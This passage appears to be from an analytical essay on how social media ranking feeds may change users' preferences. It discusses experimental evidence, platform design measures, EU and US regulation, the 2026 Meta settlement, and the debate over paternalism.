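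Researchers could test this directly by randomly choosing some people to see more chess in their feeds for three months and giving everyone the same short course on what chess videos are like. After returning all the feeds to normal and waiting a month, they would offer everyone a free evening of chess or documentaries on a site with no recommendations. If the people who had seen more chess chose it more often, neither the course nor the current feed could easily explain the difference. The extra chess might have made those people better at following games, as Stigler and Becker would say, so the researchers would need to test that too.

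### Why trials on individuals can miss the effect

Even a good experiment of this kind would compare individuals surrounded by people with ordinary feeds. *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a blog post by a former employee of a social media company, explains why this matters, using a case in which the company turned off ranking for a small share of its users for a few weeks. Those users spent less time on the platform, scrolled past more posts and engaged less with meaningful content. An internal report took these results as proof that ranking was good for people.

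The former employee objected that the ranking had already affected what everyone posted. When an algorithm picks out the best posts, people can publish many mediocre ones without consequence, because few others will see them. If the platform then turns the algorithm off for one user, all of those posts appear in her feed. If the platform had never ranked posts, many of them might not exist.

We can write this as a simple equation. Let *r* be 1 if a person has a ranked feed and 0 if she doesn't, and let *r̄* be the share of all users who have one. Her experience of the platform is then

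$$y=a\,r+b\,\bar r$$

where *a* is the effect of having a ranked feed herself and *b* the effect of everyone else having one. In a small trial, *r̄* stays close to 1 for both groups, so the difference between them is *a*. But the effect of introducing ranking for everyone is *a* + *b*. Suppose ranking improves Nadia's feed by 3 points by filtering out bad posts, and makes it worse by 4 points by encouraging people to write them. The trial would show a gain of 3, while ranking as a whole had cost her 1.

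The same problem affects experiments on what people want. If ranking rewards quarrels, Nadia's friends will write more of them, and she will see some even in a chronological feed. Her friends may also talk about their new interests when they see her. A trial that switches off only her ranking leaves these influences in place, so it may find almost no effect even if ranking has changed the tastes of her whole circle. Friends can also weaken a feed's effect. A person whose feed makes her unusually keen on quarrels may become less keen because her friends find them boring, but they couldn't have that effect if their feeds had changed them too.

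A separate difficulty is that many people in the Facebook experiment had already used ranked feeds for years by 2020. Turning the ranking off for three months tests whether its effects wear off, and some may not. In the earlier watershed example, a few weeks of election posts left Nadia quarrelling far more, even after her feed had gone back to normal. A trial that began then and removed the election posts would find no effect, even though the feed had changed her. Gauthier and colleagues' result on X fits this pattern, since turning the ranking on changed opinions and turning it off did not reverse the change.

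Researchers could come closer to measuring the full effect by changing the ranking for whole schools or towns at once, preferably among people who had just joined. Friends would then have the same kind of feed. But most of what they saw would still come from elsewhere, and people who make videos for millions would not change their videos for one town.

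## What the views ask of feed design and law

Companies and legislators have to decide how feeds should work before anyone has measured their full effect. The five views support different decisions.

| View | What a designer would do | What a legislator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured wants make people worse off | Penalise rankings that move users away from what they wanted before | Limit or tax persuasion |
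| Influence on wants is no special harm | Make recommendations honest and informative | Punish deception |
| The wrong lies in how the want is produced | Tell users how the feed influences them, and stop if they object | Ban hidden or exploitative influence |
| Feeds fail the wants people already have | Rank by considered judgements, and offer locks and stopping points | Require such tools, perhaps switched on by default |
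| Feeds can trap people in a sub-optimal equilibrium | Keep alternatives in sight and easy to return to | Help users to leave together |

Platforms have mostly tried the measures in the fourth row, which they can test without deciding whether a user's old or new tastes should count.

### Asking people what they thought

A click doesn't show what someone thought of a video after watching it, so platforms sometimes ask users directly. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, a podcast interview by Hendrix (2024), Jonathan Stray and the former Meta employee Ravi Iyer describe what they learned from a workshop with people from eight platforms. YouTube asks some viewers whether a video was informative, inspiring or misleading. Facebook has asked whether a post is good for the world. The platform trains a model on the answers to predict how each user would answer about each item.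 That prediction can be included in the item's ranking score, just like the predicted chance of a like.

Suppose X asked people the next morning whether a post had been worth their time, and its model predicted a 50 percent chance that Nadia would say yes to the chess clip and a 30 percent chance that she would say yes to the political post. In the August example, the political post led by 0.290 to 0.174. If X added the new prediction to the score with a weight of 1, the chess clip would lead by 0.674 to 0.590, and any weight above 0.58 would put it first. The timing of the question matters too, because Nadia's answer at one in the morning may differ from her answer at breakfast.

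People opened Facebook less often after it made such a change, the *New York Times* reported in November 2020. The company had trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and had ranked those posts lower. People saw fewer of them, but the company then adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

In a 2023 survey of 806 Twitter users, researchers also ranked the tweets by whether people said they wanted to see them. This produced feeds with less anger and less hostility towards the other party, but it may also have shown people less from the other side in general, which nobody intended.

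Like the Twitter ratings, these surveys cover single items, so they can miss that a user spent too long on the feed in one evening. If the feed has given Nadia a taste for quarrels, by autumn she may also say she wants more of them. Surveys therefore help with the fourth view's objection much more than with the first's.

### Quality signals

Platforms can also rate items without considering who will see them. Google pays people to judge search results using a guide of about 200 pages, and YouTube predicts whether viewers would call a video sensationalist or authoritative. Platforms can also check whether different kinds of people like the same item, since a news article that both Democrats and Republicans approve of is probably better than one that only one party likes. Stray told Hendrix no large platform had ranked by engagement alone since about 2015, but Iyer said engagement still counted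 for most of the score.

In 2019, Facebook removed all its quality signals for a group of users in an experiment called the Minimum Integrity Holdout. According to Stray, those users eventually used Facebook less. Iyer said that this long-run effect took two years to appear and that the short-run results showed the opposite. (In the transcript, he credits the long-run gain to removing the signals, but he probably misspoke, since this contradicts both Stray and the lesson he himself draws.) A manager who has to show results this quarter would therefore have reason to reject a change that would increase use only later.

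This is encouraging for the business case but is weaker evidence that users benefited. People may have returned because the feed was worth more to them, or because a more pleasant feed more easily becomes a habit.

Optimising for a different kind of engagement can also go wrong. Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants’ relationships with their users*, recounts that Facebook once prioritised time spent, which favoured professionally made videos. In 2018 it switched to encouraging interaction between people. That helped posts from friends and family, but also viral memes and divisive posts, because people comment on those too. Facebook later reduced the weight of comments and reshares for political posts, and two other platforms told a workshop that they had done something similar.

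### Buttons, pauses and defaults

The third and fourth views both favour giving users more control, but only 1 or 2 percent of people use the controls that platforms offer. One exception is the small cross on Facebook and Instagram posts, which removes a post and is used in ranking as a sign that the user didn't want it. Stray thinks people use the cross more because it is on every post. Stray also says that the data from it match what people say in surveys, which cost far more to run.

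Most people keep the settings they are given, so the default feed matters more than the range of alternatives. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Fixing the Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms offer several feeds, at least one of them designed for "long-term user value", meaning results that fit people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. That feed would be the default for minors.

Turning off autoplay or endless scrolling makes the app pause, so a person has to decide to continue. In the two-selves model, Nadia's most gripping feed hooked her impulsive self with 80 percent of clips, and she watched nine clips for a net gain of 1. If a pause let her reflective self take control half the times she would otherwise be hooked, she would watch between five and six clips, for a net gain of about 4.3. The platform would lose over a third of her viewing, which is one reason it might not add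 the pause unprompted. In a University of Chicago experiment with 76 Netflix users, people watched less, and in shorter sessions, with autoplay turned off.

A chronological feed is a blunter remedy. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that ordering posts by time rewards whoever posts most often, and that people have more trouble finding good things without personalisation. It therefore advises legislators against requiring chronological or non-personalised feeds. Someone who holds the third view might still want a chronological feed to be available, because Nadia can easily understand why each post is there.

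### Freezing the feed for a year

A platform that tests each change for two weeks may miss harm that takes months to appear. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that platforms exempt a random group of users from all design changes for at least twelve months, compare them with everyone else, and publish the results after an independent audit. The comparison would show whether a year of updates had raised clicks but left people less satisfied.

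Such a holdout has the same weakness as any trial on individuals, because exempt users still see posts by people whose feeds have changed. Satisfaction is also an unreliable measure if the updates have changed people's tastes.

A platform could reduce the second problem by showing a sample of both feeds to both groups. Because the platform assigned the groups at random, the exempt users' tastes are a good guide to what the others would have wanted without the updates. If both groups preferred the old feed, the updates made people worse off by either set of tastes. If each group preferred its own feed, the platform would have evidence that the updates had changed people, though skill and information might explain some of the difference. It would still have to choose a standard for judging the change.

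### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems. Since 2023, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have also had to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data. They must assess and reduce the risks their designs create, including risks to users' well-being. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

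The rule on parameters does little to address hidden influence. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, none of the disclosures made under it describes every source of data or how the company judges its system's success. Even with a full list of parameters, Nadia would not learn that her feed shows her more quarrels when she is lonely.

A right to choose a different feed also does little for users if the app keeps switching them back. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users who choose a feed without profiling keep it, in a case brought by the campaign group Bits of Freedom.

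The Commission's cases against TikTok address design more directly. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the Commission objected to endless scrolling because it keeps rewarding users with new videos and can put them in "autopilot mode". This objection is close to the fourth view, since someone on autopilot isn't choosing by her own ranking. TikTok called the finding "categorically false".

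On 6 November, the Commission issued a second preliminary finding on TikTok's feed, this time over the "rabbit hole effect". According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can harm people when the content concerns sadness, isolation or body image. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected this finding as "fundamentally inaccurate".

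The process the Commission describes could well change what someone wants, but the Commission only has to show that TikTok failed to deal adequately with a risk to mental health, whether or not a teenager has come to like sad videos. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, cites Amnesty International's research, in which a child's account went in under an hour from a few sad videos to a stream that included suicidal content. She welcomes the case but complains that enforcement is slow because regulators have to prove a breach without clear standards for safe design.

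### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion is material, appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

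Nadia's midnight quarrels would be a hard case. The Act covers distortion even when it is only an effect of the system, so the company couldn't escape the ban just by saying it never meant to change her behaviour. But a regulator would still have to show that the feed used one of the banned techniques, and that lost sleep and bad temper amount to significant harm. The Act's preamble helps a little with showing harm, because it recognises harm that accumulates over time. A related ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but being tired and lonely after eleven at night doesn't fit easily into any of these.

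The harm threshold also limits the ban to hidden influence that causes significant harm. A feed could secretly give Nadia a taste for chess without breaking the ban, as long as the chess did her no such harm. Crisp would still object to the secret influence.

### An off switch for compulsive use

The European Commission's *Making your online experience fairer* (2026) announced a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. The Act would cover every trader with an online interface, whereas the Digital Services Act's ban on manipulative design covers only online platforms and leaves out practices that older consumer law already governs. The proposal is not yet law, and neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, has taken a position on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

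One part of the proposal would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and another deals with features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for using an app every day. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), services would have to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, if the company designed them for that purpose or could reasonably have foreseen the effect. Because a foreseeable effect would be enough, nobody would have to show that the software or the company intended it, which was a difficulty that troubled the philosophers.

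*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proposal also counts continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could then protect Nadia when she decides whether to watch another late clip, even though she pays no money for it.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves. The Commission considered having the features off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and make services less pleasant. Of the respondents to its consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted the features off unless a user turned them on. People who answer such consultations tend to have strong opinions, so this figure is a poor guide to what the public wants.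 The evidence that only 1 or 2 percent of users use their controls is a better reason to doubt that the switch will have much effect.

Most people in the *Digital Addiction* experiment who could set limits did so, with some guidance. A switch that an app shows everyone once may work much better than the same switch hidden in a menu.

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, defend regulation on the grounds that manipulative and addictive designs undermine people's autonomy as well as their well-being. One can be harmed without the other, as in the chess club case, and the proposal mostly treats them separately. The ban on manipulative interfaces protects autonomy, and the off switch helps with self-control.

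The European Parliament has gone further for minors, calling in a non-binding resolution for a ban on engagement-based recommender systems, according to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*. The Commission has also proposed a separate KIDS Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to include "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

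### American feed laws and free speech

New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors. Roughly, a platform may not use a minor's personal data to choose posts for them unless a parent agrees. The laws apply whether or not a particular feed has caused compulsive use or changed anyone's wants. They treat personalisation as a sign of the danger, so they would also restrict a feed that used personal data to help a teenager find good documentaries.

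NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged California's law under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In September 2025, the federal appeals court for the region declined to block the feed restrictions as a whole, partly because a ranking may or may not count as expression, depending on how the particular feed works. The court did block a rule requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default.

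In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The majority thought that a platform expresses itself when it arranges posts according to its own content standards. A feed that ranks purely by engagement may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one whose owner adds judgements about quality, so the better-designed feed could be harder to regulate.

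### Trials over platform design

Lawsuits have produced larger changes than these laws. In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child, and awarded her $6 million. In August, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland over alleged harm to children. Meta ended the case within ten days by settling with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

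Under its settlement, Meta will pay $12 billion, and about $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026) reports that users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change, and no access from midnight to six in the morning. Meta must also offer them a feed that isn't personalised. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta will also hide like counts from teenagers by default and prompt them to take breaks. The settlement does not restrict endless scrolling, and claims by individuals and school districts continue.

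These terms deal mainly with self-control and harm to minors. At dinner, Nadia would have chosen a midnight block, but teenagers don't get to choose this one. The block might also help with the collective trap, because a teenager who can't get on Instagram at one in the morning misses less if her friends can't either. The condition about rivals matters too, because adults who left Instagram in the 2020 experiment spent the freed time on other apps, so a limit on Meta alone might mostly send teenagers to TikTok.

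TikTok settled with Alabama a month later. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, considers TikTok's commitments weaker than Meta's. Her larger objection is that states are using private agreements to get rules that courts would strike down as laws, while affected users have no chance to challenge them. On like counts, for example, Meta has now agreed to roughly what the appeals court stopped California from requiring.

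It is too early to know whether the terms work, and the public may never find out. Meta must give an independent auditor access to its data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

### Wants as a legal target

The table gives the main aim of each rule and its position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Position | Main target |
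|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, parameters and a feed without profiling | In force | Hidden influence |
| Digital Services Act, February finding against TikTok | Preliminary | Loss of self-control |
| Digital Services Act, November finding against TikTok | Preliminary | Harm to minors and vulnerable adults |
| AI Act, manipulative techniques | In force | Hidden influence that causes significant harm |
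| Digital Fairness Act, manipulative interfaces | Proposed | Hidden influence |
| Digital Fairness Act, off switch | Proposed | Loss of self-control |
| New York and California feed laws | Passed in 2024; California's partly blocked | Harm to minors |
| Meta settlement | Agreed in August 2026 | Harm to minors and loss of self-control |

None of these rules makes it unlawful to change what a person wants. This is probably wise given the evidence, since a court would need to know what Nadia wanted before, what the feed did to her and which of her tastes should count. Lost sleep and hidden settings are much easier to prove. But a feed could comply with every rule in the table and still shift an adult's taste from documentaries to quarrels, as long as it did so openly, offered an off switch and didn't seriously harm her health.

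### The charge of paternalism

One objection to nearly all these measures is that they replace one attempt to shape people with another. A platform that shows Nadia fewer arguments because its designers think they are bad for her also influences what she will want next year. If it was wrong for the feed to give her a taste for arguments, it may seem just as wrong for a designer or legislator to give her a taste for documentaries.

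Philosophers have discussed a version of this objection to Click-Gap, a ranking change Facebook introduced in 2019. It lowers the rank of links to sites that get many more clicks from Facebook than from the rest of the web, as fake news sites often do. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham called it paternalistic, because Facebook acted to make its users better informed without regard to whether they wanted this. They still thought Click-Gap was justified, because everyone affected could reasonably endorse it.

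Donohue rejects the label of paternalism. By the definition those three philosophers use, a driver who stops for a pedestrian only for her sake, without caring whether she would prefer him to drive on, is acting paternalistically, which seems absurd. Donohue argues that paternalism is wrong because it takes over decisions that properly belong to someone else. Caring about another person's well-being isn't wrong in itself, and companies should be able to treat their users' well-being as a direct reason to act.

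This answer works well for some measures. X already has to choose a weight for replies, so lowering it from 5 to 2 for Nadia's sake takes no decision away from her. Locking an adult out of the app at midnight does take a decision away, but a lock she asked for at dinner carries out her own decision, even if she resents it at one in the morning. A ranking based on surveys isn't paternalistic by either definition if it follows what she says she wants.

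The reply helps less when it is unclear whose decision something is. Donohue accepts that companies don't have complete legitimate control over their platforms, and that users and society have a strong claim to some of it. Nadia could say that what she reads in her own time is her business, and that a company interferes with it by quietly removing quarrels from her feed, even if it means well. The company could answer that it has to put the posts in some order. But it could also tell her what it is doing and let her restore the quarrels.

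Legislators have a harder case to make, because a law binds people who disagree with it. An off switch barely restricts adults. Turning endless scrolling off by default restricts them slightly more, but they can turn it back on. Banning it would take it away from people who enjoy it and have no trouble stopping. Such people exist, since some participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment had hardly any excess use. The objection is weaker for children, because other people already make many decisions for them, but it is still an open question whether their parents, the state or Meta should make this one.
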